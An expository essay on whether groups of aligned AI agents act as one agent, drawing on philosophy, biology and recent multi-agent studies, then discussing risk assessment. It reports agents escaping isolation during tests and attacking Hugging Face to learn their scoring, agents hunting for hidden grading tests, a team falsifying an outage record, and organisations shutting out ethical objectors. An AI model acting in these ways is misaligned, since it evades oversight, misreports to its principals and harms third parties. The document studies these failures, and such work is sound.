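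Their method is causal abstraction, which compares a detailed model of a system with a simpler one. A heating engineer, for example, predicts what will happen in a boiler from its temperature and pressure, without following each water molecule. The simple model is a valid abstraction if it agrees with the detailed model about the effects of changes to the system. One tests this by making a change in the detailed model and translating the results into the simple model's terms, then translating the change itself and using the simple model to predict the results. The two results must match for every change that the translation covers, and also when one changes nothing.

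For the claims department, the detailed model would contain 100 AI agents, and the simple model would contain one agent, "the department", which wants claims settled correctly. If a regulator doubles the penalty for wrong refusals, the simple model predicts that the department will pay more of the doubtful claims. The department counts as one agent if the 100 agents in the detailed model do the same, and the two models also agree about all other relevant changes. Matching the department's current behaviour isn't enough, because a system without goals could behave the same way by coincidence.

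Even a stone maximises its utility if every outcome has the same utility for it, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent "non-trivial" only if it would behave differently in at least two situations. They prove that a group whose members never adapt cannot be a non-trivial agent, provided that the translation preserves all the information on which the group acts. A hundred programs that kept following the same rules after the regulator doubled the penalty would be such a group.

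A group can pass the test without a shared goal. Many learning systems have an "actor" and a "critic". The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only goal is accuracy. The actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Suppose the critic estimates that one repair firm, North, does a good job 60% of the time and another, South, does so 80% of the time, so the actor chooses South. If South's rate falls to 50%, the critic revises its estimate and the actor switches to North. An agent that wanted good repairs would make the same choices.

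Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match is exact for a simple system that makes one decision. The actor and the critic together are one agent that maximises the reward, although neither has this goal. The result also explains how a system can have an incentive to influence its surroundings even when an analysis of each part finds none.

### Two agents with the same payoff

Two agents that do share a goal can still fail the test. In a game that Jørgensen and colleagues describe, each agent chooses 0 or 1, and both receive the same payoff:

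| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the agents are two claims handlers who often exchange files. Choosing 0 means using an old file format, and choosing 1 means using a better new one. If they use different formats, they cannot read each other's files.

Each handler makes the best response to what the other is doing. If handler 2 uses the old format, handler 1 gets 1 by using it too and nothing by switching, so it keeps the old format. The same is true for handler 2. The pair can therefore settle on either format, and neither handler then has a reason to switch alone. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the new format, which gives 2 instead of 1. The detailed model allows two outcomes and the simple model only one, so the pair is not one agent.

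The handlers want the same thing and, unlike the handlers who chose repair firms, know everything relevant. Their problem is that each treats the others' choices as fixed. In a department of 100, a handler that switched formats while the other 99 kept the old one would do harm, so all 100 could go on using the old format indefinitely.

Jørgensen and colleagues show that the pair does become one agent when each handler asks what would be best if the other adapted to its choice, rather than what is best given the other's choice. If the other follows, they get 1 with the old format and 2 with the new one, so both choose the new format, as a single agent would. This reasoning requires each to know that the other is an agent and what it wants, which is easy to know in a perfectly aligned collective.

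This reasoning would not be enough if both formats were worth 2. One handler might then choose the old format and the other the new one, each expecting the other to follow. They would need a convention for breaking ties, though two instances of one model would probably break a tie the same way.

An ordinary organisation would solve the problem by announcing that everyone will switch to the new format on Monday. Aligned agents would believe the announcement and follow it without any incentive. On this test, a rule or a message can turn several agents into one, so a collective may become a single agent by being well organised.

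Whether separate information also prevents unity depends on what the single agent in the simple model knows. The handlers who chose repair firms without exchanging messages pass the test if that agent has seen neither claim, but fail it if the agent has seen both.

### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested the idea on simulated countries, whose citizens disagree about what they want. The simulation had five countries and 1,000 citizens in total, and each country voted on how much pollution to produce. A citizen's utility was

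*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is the pollution from the citizen's own country and *Q* is the total from all five. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* varied from citizen to citizen. Citizens therefore benefited from some pollution at home, which might come from industry, but less and less as it increased, and the world's total pollution harmed them.

Jørgensen and colleagues then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 such changes how to translate citizens' preferences into a country's, and the researchers tested it on 500 others. As a baseline, they predicted that pollution would stay at its level before the change. They compared three voting methods:

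- Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting: citizens report their preferences, payments make it worthwhile to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total utility for its citizens.
- Median voting: the middle vote wins.
- Random dictator: one randomly chosen citizen decides for the country.

| Voting method | Average error, country as one agent | Average error, baseline | Difference |
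|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, the citizens' utility functions add up to another function of the same form, so each country is mathematically guaranteed to be exactly one agent, and the remaining error comes from the neural network's estimates. Median voting doesn't guarantee that a country will be one agent, so its result is more informative. Under a random dictator, whoever decides has consistent preferences, but nobody can predict who that will be.

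On this test, a shared goal is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for counting as one agent. The citizens had different goals, but two of the voting methods made their countries behave much like single agents. The two handlers had the same goal and could still get stuck with the old file format.

Alignment would still have mattered in these countries. If all the citizens of each country had wanted the same thing, all three voting methods would have produced the same result, and even a random dictator's choice would have been predictable.

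Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation is only a proof of concept. They drew the citizens' preferences from fairly narrow ranges, so no country contained hostile camps. Each country also had to choose only one number, whereas a claims department makes thousands of decisions that may affect one another. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss how one could apply the test to groups of language models, but they haven't done so.

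The test also counts some sets of agents as one agent even though they hardly seem to be a group. For example, 100 aligned handlers might work in separate buildings, never communicate, and settle unrelated claims. If each settles its own claims as well as possible, together they do what a single agent would do with all the claims. Anyone who only wants to predict their decisions can treat them as one agent. But when one handler discovers an error, the others never learn of it, so they have no common point of view in Rovane's sense.

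### How biologists recognise an organism

Biologists face a similar question about honeybee colonies. A colony contains tens of thousands of bees, but they depend on one another so much that some biologists consider the colony an organism. In *Beyond society* (2009), David Queller and Joan Strassmann propose that an organism is a unit whose parts cooperate a great deal and have very little conflict. The parts need not touch each other or have the same genes. They call a group with a lot of both cooperation and conflict a society.

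By this standard, the insurer's 100 employees are a society. Replacing them with perfectly aligned AI agents removes all conflict but doesn't ensure cooperation. The 100 handlers in separate buildings would have no conflict and almost no cooperation, so they would not be an organism. The AI department, where agents divide up the work and correct one another's mistakes, would be a much better candidate.

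Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen set a stricter standard in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009). Natural selection tends to produce animals that behave as if each were trying to maximise its fitness, roughly its number of descendants, so biologists often treat animals this way. Gardner and Grafen worked out when biologists can treat a group the same way.

Their argument builds on an equation by the geneticist George Price. Suppose a population consists of groups of equal size. Let *z* be how much of a trait an individual has and *w* its fitness, scaled so that the average is 1, and let *Z* and *W* be the averages for its group. If offspring inherit the trait exactly, its average changes from one generation to the next by

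Cov(*W*, *Z*) + E[cov(*w*, *z*)].

The first term is the effect of selection between groups, which is positive if groups with more of the trait have more offspring. The second term is the average effect of selection within groups.

Two hypothetical nests hold two insects each. In the first, one insect guards the entrance and leaves 1 descendant on average, while its idle companion leaves 1.6. The second nest has no guard, and its two idle insects leave 0.7 each. Selection between nests raises the share of guards by 0.075, because the guarded nest leaves more descendants. Selection within nests lowers it by 0.075, because the guard leaves fewer descendants than its companion. These effects cancel, so a quarter of the next generation will be guards, as before. Selection is not turning the nests into units that maximise their own success, because it also favours insects that leave the guarding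 to others.

Gardner and Grafen conclude that a group counts as a maximising agent only if there is no selection within it. This can happen either because all members are genetically identical, so that *z* never varies within a group, or because something suppresses all competition between members, so that *w* never varies. If both insects in the first nest always left 1.3 descendants, the idle one would gain nothing from idling, and the share of guards would rise from 25% to 32.5%.

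Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which would develop into males, but other workers eat nearly all of them. Because of this suppression, the colony has little open conflict even though its members' genetic interests differ. A collective that passes the biological test is therefore not necessarily aligned, since its members may cooperate only because they are policed.

### Whether the biological criteria apply to minds

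Conflict is central to these criteria because natural selection can produce coordination. Once the members of a group can succeed only together, groups whose members coordinate well leave more descendants, and coordination improves over many generations. An AI collective has no such history unless its developer trains the members together and rewards their joint results. Separately trained agents might therefore coordinate badly even without conflict, for example if some keep using an old file format.

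The condition that members be identical doesn't carry over to AI, either. Genetically identical insects share evolutionary interests because a gene spreads equally well through any insect that passes on a copy of it. Copying software doesn't create this link, so two identical copies of an AI can have conflicting goals, such as each getting the credit for itself.

The biological criteria also don't require the parts to share information. When a honeybee swarm looks for a new home, scouts inspect different sites and dance to advertise the ones they have found. The swarm moves after enough scouts have gathered at one site, although most of its bees have never seen it. The colony can still be an organism even though its scouts know different things. But being one organism is not the same as having one mind, since a tree is an organism and has no beliefs.

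A single mind can also contain a lot of conflict. Someone who wants to quit smoking and also wants a cigarette is still one person. On Rovane's account, this is because the smoker is committed to settling what she should do, all things considered. Low conflict is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a single mind, but it makes unity easier to achieve, since agents with the same goal only have to reconcile their beliefs and plans.

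Some philosophers would apply a much stricter biological test. Fourie describes "enactivist" accounts, which count a system as an agent only if it maintains its own boundaries and its norms come from what it needs to keep existing. On one application of this view, current language models are not agents. An insurer's AI department would also fail the test, however well aligned its models were, because the insurer decides which processes belong to it.

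### Four verdicts on a perfectly aligned collective

All four tests require something beyond perfect alignment for a collective to count as one agent, and an organisation can often supply it through procedures and communication. On List and Pettit's account, a collective can be one agent while every member remains an agent too, whereas on Rovane's account the members lose some of their independence.

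| Test | What makes a group one | Verdict on a perfectly aligned collective | What happens to the members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional (List and Pettit) | Beliefs and goals of its own, and the capacity to act on them consistently | One agent if it has a procedure for forming consistent judgements | They remain agents, so the collective is also an organisation |
| Rational unity (Rovane) | A commitment to reasoning from a single point of view | One agent if its members treat contradictions between them as errors to correct | They remain separate agents only so far as they keep points of view of their own |
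| Predictive (Jørgensen and colleagues) | A single-agent model predicts how the group responds to changes | One agent if its members reliably find the best joint plan, but not if they can get stuck with a worse one | They remain agents in the detailed model |
| Biological (Queller and Strassmann) | A lot of cooperation and very little conflict | One organism if its members also cooperate closely | They become parts of the organism but may still act on separate information |

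## How present groups of AI agents behave

No existing collective is perfectly aligned, and it would be hard to prove that one was. But many groups of AI agents are instances of one model working on one task. They have no salaries or careers, and usually little to gain at one another's expense. If such a group does worse than a single agent, or makes choices that a single agent wouldn't, conflicts of interest are probably not the main reason.

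Comparing the group with a single agent that runs on the same model helps separate the effects of working as a group from the model's general weaknesses, but it does not show that the members share a goal. A developer who tells one instance to cut costs and another to look for legal risks may unintentionally give them different goals.

### One agent and several with the same budget

Several agents usually do more computing than one, so a group may beat a single agent merely because it thinks for longer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) removed this advantage by giving both the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while working towards an answer. Their questions required several facts in a row. For example, a model might have to identify the building where two countries signed a treaty, then the building's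 architect, then the architect's birthplace.

They compared a single agent with five kinds of group, including sequential groups, debates and ensembles. In a sequential group, a planner breaks the question into steps, workers solve them one after another, and a final agent combines the results. In a debate, two agents answer separately and criticise each other's answers before a third gives the final answer. In an ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks the best. The table gives the average share of correct answers across four models and two sets of questions.

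| Thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential group | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With only 100 tokens the models hardly reason, so the first row isn't very informative. With 1,000 tokens one agent does best, and with 10,000 the debate and the ensemble do almost as well.

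Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can see, including its earlier reasoning, and *M* the messages that the agents in a group write on the basis of *C*. Then

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*),

where I(*Y*; *C*) measures how much *C* reveals about *Y*. In other words, a summary cannot reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises. An agent that has *C* could write the same messages itself and draw the same conclusions from them, so in theory it never has to do worse than the group. Team theory compares many agents with one in much the same way.

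Real models don't make perfect use of all the information in their context. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the tokens in the material with random ones, a single agent still did better than a group working in sequence, but when they replaced 70%, the group did clearly better. Breaking the work into steps seems to help when misleading material would cause errors in a single line of reasoning.

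The theorem also assumes that one agent can see everything. That is realistic for a short question but not for a claims department, whose files would not fit into any instance's context window. Comparing systems at equal budgets also ignores the time that several agents save by reading in parallel. Developers can therefore have good reasons to use several agents even if they get slightly less from each token. Tran and Kiela cite Anthropic's 2025 account of its own multi-agent research system, which attributes much of the apparent advantage of such systems to their extra computation.

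### What goes wrong between agents with a common task

In programming, one agent's work often depends on another's. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of AI agents on 652 programming tasks. In each task, the agents had to add different features to the same software. The two features were compatible, but they usually required changes to overlapping parts of the code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two versions and counted the task as a success only if both features worked.

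Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, two leading models of 2025, succeeded in about 25% of the tasks when each agent added one of two features. A single agent adding both features succeeded about twice as often. Messages between the agents made their two versions easier to merge, but did not make the result more likely to work.

*CooperBench* traces the failures to three causes, which *AECP* (2026), a paper about communication between coding agents, sums up as follows:

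- Expectation: an agent fails to take account of plans or changes that its partner has told it about.
- Commitment: an agent promises a change and doesn't make it, while its partner relies on the promise.
- Communication: the agents never establish the shared information that a joint decision requires.

Only failures of communication result from missing information. *AECP* points out that in the other two cases, the agents had communicated and then acted inconsistently with what they had said. More bandwidth would not have prevented this. Marschak and Radner's theory would not have predicted it either, because the team members in their theory always carry out the plan and make the best use of every message.

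Some of the failures in *CooperBench* could come from a mild conflict of interest between the agents. They had no obvious human reason to break a promise, such as laziness or caring more about another project, but their goals differed slightly. Each agent saw only the description of its own feature and had the goal of getting that feature into the merged code. An agent that took this goal literally might have been willing to break its partner's feature.

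*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) gave agents something closer to a shared goal by asking each team for one joint program. The study recorded 1,902 runs with up to 16 instances of Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one task, the agents held different parts of the program's description and had to put them together. In another, the program was a chain of calculations, and each agent wrote one or more of the steps.

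One version of the chain had eight steps for calculating invoices. When eight agents wrote one step each, the team failed in all ten runs because the agents never agreed whether to round after each step or only at the end, though they discussed rounding in every run. The choice mattered because the tests required exact results. If two steps each add 0.4 cents, rounding after each step gives zero cents, while rounding at the end gives one cent. The question concerned how two agents' steps fit together, and neither agent was responsible for it.

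This failure doesn't look like a conflict of interest, since no agent gained anything from either rule. The team lacked a way to settle the question. A human team would probably have asked its manager, which suggests that the agents needed one too. But when Destefanis and Aste made one agent the coordinator, the agents did not start routing messages through it, and the teams did not reliably succeed more often. However, only the coordinator's own instructions mentioned the appointment, and a human manager would not achieve much either if the staff had not been told. The result is therefore weak evidence against hierarchy, though it does show that giving an agent a title is not enough to create a hierarchy.

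The teams organised themselves according to who needed to know what. When the description of the program was scattered, almost everyone wrote to everyone else. When the work formed a chain, agents had few direct contacts, and in teams of 16 they had hardly any. In teams of eight where only four agents had part of the description, the other four sent 62% of all messages, because they had to ask for everything.

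As teams got larger, the number of messages at first grew almost with the square of team size, as the number of possible pairs does. Much of this growth came from an early round of introductions. The number of messages levelled off in the largest teams as agents addressed everyone at once. Requiring teams of eight to coordinate through shared files reduced the text they produced by about 42% when they had to piece together the description, but added work when they wrote a chain.

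Destefanis and Aste also noticed that the agents looked for the hidden tests that would grade their program, without being instructed to. In 244 further runs, the researchers replaced the hidden material with placeholder files, and the agents still looked for it in about four-fifths of the runs. A group can therefore share an aim, such as passing a test, that differs from the one in its instructions, and its members would be no less aligned with one another.

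### An AI consultancy and an AI software team

A group can also succeed at its task but behave differently from a single agent. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with "AI organisations", groups of agents that ran on the same model and had different roles but a common goal, in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They deliberately used 12 tasks in which business success conflicted with ethics. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and most of the agents ran on its Claude models.

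Ten of the tasks went to an AI consultancy. Each was a client's request for a business proposal and resembled a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. The agents worked as managers, specialists such as cost analysts, or interns who searched the web. They emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the proposal. For comparison, a single agent was given a list of the same roles and told to simulate a discussion between them before writing.

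The other two tasks went to an AI software team, in which a project manager divided the work among programmers who had to get one another's approval. One program had to recommend news articles to maximise views. The researchers had given false articles more views on average, so recommending misinformation would attract more views. The other program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so the cheapest policy would miss patients who needed treatment.

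A language model graded the proposals. For business value, it used criteria from consulting competitions, such as innovation, cost savings and whether the client could act on the advice. For ethics, it used eight criteria adapted from Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, including dignity and freedom from discrimination. The researchers scored the software without a model, by running it and measuring views, costs, misinformation and missed cases. They converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

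The table shows how far the organisations' scores differed from those of single agents for two versions of Claude.

| Setting | Score | Difference with Opus 4.1 | Difference with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Business | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Consultancy | Ethics | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News | Business | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| News | Ethics | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Hospital | Business | +0.163 | +0.013 |
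| Hospital | Ethics | −0.154 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, the organisations achieved better business results but behaved less ethically than single agents in all three settings, and the differences were very large in the consultancy. In one scenario, a regional bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. According to a summary by Shen and colleagues, the single agent recognised that the most profitable plan would be predatory lending and instead proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. The organisation proposed finding customers in poor areas and offering them loans with automatic refinancing. The single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 and 0.35.

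Part of the difference arose because single agents refused the task more often, which earned them a perfect ethics score. A single agent's refusal ended the project, but when some agents in an organisation refused, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. If ten agents each refused half the time, independently of one another, all ten would refuse only about once in a thousand cases. Copies of one model are not independent, but a project can still continue as long as a few of them are willing.

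But refusals accounted for only about 22% of the ethics gap in the consultancy. Among the proposals that did what the client asked, those from organisations were still much less ethical than those from single agents. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from also scored the organisations lower on ethics, at an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

Shen and colleagues read transcripts to find out why. When a manager divided up a task, considerations it left out of the subtasks tended to disappear. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, but agents that made financial projections or searched the web did only those tasks. A single agent always saw the whole problem. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents added fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, while 37 of 50 teams relied on a language model's predictions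 alone.

Even when an agent noticed a problem, this often changed nothing. In the consultancy, agents ignored emails about ethics and then left the senders out of later conversations. In one run of the news task, a programmer devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced program but approved the strategy without mentioning the inconsistency.

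By Rovane's test, each of these organisations was several agents, because its members did not treat contradictions between them as errors they had to correct together. Leaving objectors out of a conversation also looks like internal politics, although no member could gain a promotion by doing it.

The study doesn't show that perfectly aligned agents would behave this way, because the roles may have changed the agents' goals. An agent told to act as a financial specialist may care mostly about the financial part of the proposal. It would then rank outcomes differently from the other agents, even though they all run on the same weights. An experiment could tell every agent to care about the whole proposal while still showing it only a part, which would separate this effect from the effect of dividing up the information.

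The results for Opus 4.5 suggest that dividing up work does not always change how a group weighs business against ethics. With this newer model, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent, the ethics gap between single agents and organisations almost closed in the consultancy and hospital tasks. The gap remained in the news task, where both became more ethical by the same amount. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed no consistent gap, but its single agents scored low on ethics too.

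Shen and colleagues also tested 90 differently organised consultancies of 3 to 16 agents. Whether a consultancy had a hierarchy made little difference to its ethics. The proportion of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered more.

The design has other limits. The researchers chose tasks in which ethics and profit conflict, so the results don't show how often organisations behave worse in ordinary work. The people who checked the ethics scores were not experts in ethics. Single programming agents got extra rounds to complete their larger job, but extra rounds are not the same as an equal computing budget.

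### A team that settled on a misleading record

The consultancy's agents disagreed about what to do, but in a smaller experiment by Rohit Krishnan, agents came to agree on a misleading account of what had happened. *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, a post on his blog Strange Loop Canon, describes a simulated service company in which five AI agents headed operations, finance, customer relations, engineering and compliance. The company had email, chat, work orders and billing records, and each agent could see and change different parts of them.

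An important customer, a medical company, suffered an outage. If the outage lasted beyond a certain time, the service company had to give the customer credit and review the case. A clock in the billing system tracked the time. Information about the outage arrived gradually, and in the fifth round all five agents received evidence that settled what had happened.

The agents had settled on a different account before the decisive evidence arrived. The finance agent wrote about "release timing" without mentioning the decision to withhold an approval, which was part of the cause. The engineering agent based its note on finance's and left the decision out entirely, and the operations agent then updated the work order to match. After the evidence arrived, the agents wrote five more reports but changed nothing. The company's final records showed the clock as stopped, although the outage had lasted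 long enough for the customer to qualify for credit.

A single agent in the same scenario did not make this mistake. Krishnan therefore concludes that the individual agents were aligned and that the error came from combining them. He suspects that the agents preferred their own earlier accounts and took their job descriptions too literally. Missing information cannot fully explain the error, because all the agents eventually had the decisive evidence. But a single agent would not have received a shortened account from another agent.

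The experiment was informal, and Krishnan had to search for a scenario that produced the effect. In several earlier versions the agents kept the record accurate, for example because the evidence was too clear or because their instructions told them to read carefully and correct outdated explanations. He reports several failures in the later versions but does not say how often they occurred, so the experiment shows only that such errors can happen.

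In one of the unsuccessful versions, all the agents could read the same documents. The effect disappeared, and the company behaved "like a group editing one note". Krishnan treated this as a flaw in his test, but shared documents would be a cheap way for an insurer to make its claims department act more like one agent.

### Division of labour in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of AI agents. It meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found a way to exchange messages, and many went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents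 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Around 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had the self-referring goal of passing its own task. But many of the tasks were impossible, and a general way of getting a passing score would have helped every agent with an impossible task. Their interests therefore overlapped a great deal but were not identical.

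The agents divided the work into large projects, each with dozens or hundreds of members. One person can also work on several projects, so this alone does not make them many agents. It is more revealing that they named owners for shared resources and used words such as "HOLD", "STOP" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with one another's work. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding. Another agent looked up how others had handled a similar situation, announced a countdown and took over when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the agent that had taken over.

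These rules did not always work. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto an important step and went ahead when none of them replied. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a "HOLD". After one agent accidentally posted in another's name, some began to sign their messages so that readers could check who had sent them, whereas a single agent does not normally have to check that its thoughts are its own.

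Similar agents sometimes had the same idea separately. One agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later, another agent apparently invented the mailbox again, which a single agent would not have needed to do, and this time the idea spread.

### Leadership and refusal

One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. However, the main coordinators of the attack were other agents.

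Most agents seem to have joined the attack to find out more about how the test would score them, rather than because they were given orders. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted to learn more about the scoring, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping others. The attack was therefore more like many agents reaching the same decision for similar reasons than like one leader's plan.

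About 500 of the 1,200 agents never joined the attack, most of them probably because they weren't running at the right time rather than because they objected. Of the 533 agents that were active on the board when the attack gathered pace, more than 90% quickly joined. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused entirely because it considered the activity malicious, and a few others that limited what they did.

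Near-unanimity is weak evidence that the group is one agent, because instances of one model that face the same problem will often decide the same way even if they have never communicated. The refusal shows that a member could still come to its own conclusion, and it did not stop the others. A single agent that decided against the attack would not have carried it out.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. Recruiters looked for volunteers that had little computing budget left and so had little to lose. One agent promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had no chance of a good score anyway and that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent appears to have gone ahead. In a perfectly aligned collective, the recruiter would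 have needed only to show that the experiment was worthwhile, without appealing to a promise.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They warn that these agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. One researcher also told them that the agents in the group had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, so their readiness to help one another may not have arisen spontaneously.

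Journalists soon wrote of a "swarm" and a "hive mind". In *The Hermon Moment*, the philosopher Alexei Grinbaum (2026) explains that people use such descriptions to make sense of a process too large to follow, by telling it as a story with a protagonist. He argues that the group was more than a collection of individuals because its rules and projects outlasted particular members, and because agents treated its demands as reasons to act. One agent wrote, "We should obey collective." But he does not call the group a corporate agent, because its membership kept changing and it had no unified procedure for making decisions.

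The same gap appears under List and Pettit's account. The agents could veto one another's plans, but they had no settled way to turn 1,200 sets of beliefs into one consistent view.

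## What changes for risk assessment

Before an insurer lets a department of 100 AI agents settle claims, an assessor has to work out what could go wrong. She can test each agent, the links between the agents, or the department as a whole. A department can act as one agent on some tasks and as several on others, so she can't simply test it as a whole, as she would a single agent. Each kind of test misses some of the things that could go wrong.

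### Testing agents, links and the whole department

Testing each agent takes the least work, especially if all 100 are instances of one model with the same instructions, because what the assessor learns about one then mostly applies to the rest. For example, she might find that handlers misread a certain exclusion in the policy. She would miss failures that arise when every agent does its own step correctly but the steps don't fit together, as happened to the programming team that never agreed when to round.

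*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a message or a shared file. It describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies work together. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

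A test of o3 alone might have shown that it sometimes invents things, but it would not have shown that the agents treated one another's files as evidence. An assessor would have had to test how the agents used those files, for instance by planting an empty one and watching what they did with it. The agents didn't need conflicting goals to make this mistake, so perfectly aligned agents could make it too.

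However, testing the link between a sender and a receiver will not reveal a misconception they share, because the message arrives intact and the receiver agrees with it. Testing agents in pairs will also miss failures that build up over many rounds among many agents.

Testing the whole department means giving it realistic claims and checking the settlements. This can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't show which agent or link caused them, and it easily misses rare ones. If the department goes badly wrong on one claim in 10,000, a test with 10,000 claims has a 37% chance of missing the problem. Such tests also need many runs, because the number of possible situations grows rapidly with the number of agents, and two runs from the same starting point can end differently. The assessor also won't notice that the department's goal is wrong if she judges the settlements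 by the same standard.

### How current frameworks draw the unit

Reid and colleagues, in their framework for the Australian government's industry department, advise organisations to "test the system, not its components", because agents that are safe individually can still fail together. The assessor should assemble the agents as they will work in practice, starting in a closed environment with few agents and a limited range of actions, and adding more as her confidence grows. She should also inject faults where agents hand over work, for example by corrupting an intermediate result or making an agent unavailable, and measure whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. Reid and colleagues still want organisations to make single agents reliable, since many chains of errors start with one agent's mistake.

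Other recent frameworks also assess more than a single agent. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates the joint trajectory, meaning everything the agents do and all the messages between them. *Position* (2026), which calls for behavioural tests of AI, treats the agent in its environment as the unit to assess. For a claims handler, that environment would include its colleagues and their files.

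*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing single agents, their interactions, and the protocol that coordinates them. A single-agent test may cover very little. In the guide's example, a critic agent has to reject a dangerous dose of insulin, but the test replaces the language model with a fixed reply that begins with "REJECT". The test therefore checks whether the software passes on the verdict, but not whether the model would have reached it.

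According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), tests of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks of information between agents. Collusion here means agents working together to get round a safety rule that applies to each of them. In a perfectly aligned collective this would be ordinary cooperation, so alignment is no reason to skip testing the collective for it.

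Alignment makes some tests unnecessary, but perhaps not many. Reid and colleagues distinguish between agents that one organisation controls, agents of several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and agents that meet strangers on the open internet. Their framework includes failures from conflicting incentives, such as deceptive bargaining, only when several organisations are involved. For a single organisation, their main examples are misunderstood messages, spreading errors, false consensus and leaks of confidential data. None of these requires a conflict of interest, so the insurer would still have to test its department for all of them.

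The insurer could also define the system too narrowly. Reid and colleagues warn that if a customer uses an AI agent to deal with a company's agents, the customer's agent becomes part of the system, although the company doesn't control it. Policyholders' agents might learn which wording gets a doubtful claim paid, and a test of the department alone would not reveal this. The insurer could test the department with imitation customers built from its own model, but Reid and colleagues consider this less valid than testing with the real agents, and the imitations would tend to share the department's blind spots.

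### Five reviewers with one shared flaw

Suppose five AI reviewers check every payment, and a bad payment goes out only if all five miss it. Each reviewer misses 10% of bad payments. If their misses are independent, the probability that all five miss a given bad payment is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

Now suppose that a fifth of each reviewer's misses come from one flaw they share, such as a tendency to trust any document with an official letterhead. This flaw makes all five miss 2% of bad payments. Among the other 98%, each reviewer independently misses about 8.2%, which keeps its total at 10%. The probability that all five miss is

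0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082⁵ ≈ 0.020004,

or about 2 in 100. That is 2,000 times as many bad payments as with independent misses.

| Number of reviewers | All miss, if misses are independent | All miss, if a fifth of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.00% |

Adding reviewers beyond the third hardly helps. If the insurer instead halved the misses that the reviewers share, it would halve the number of bad payments that get through.

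In engineering, a common-cause failure happens when one shared flaw makes several components fail at the same time. A component's beta factor is the share of its failures that come from the common cause, which is 0.2 in the example. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) says the beta factor is still the default way to model common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems.

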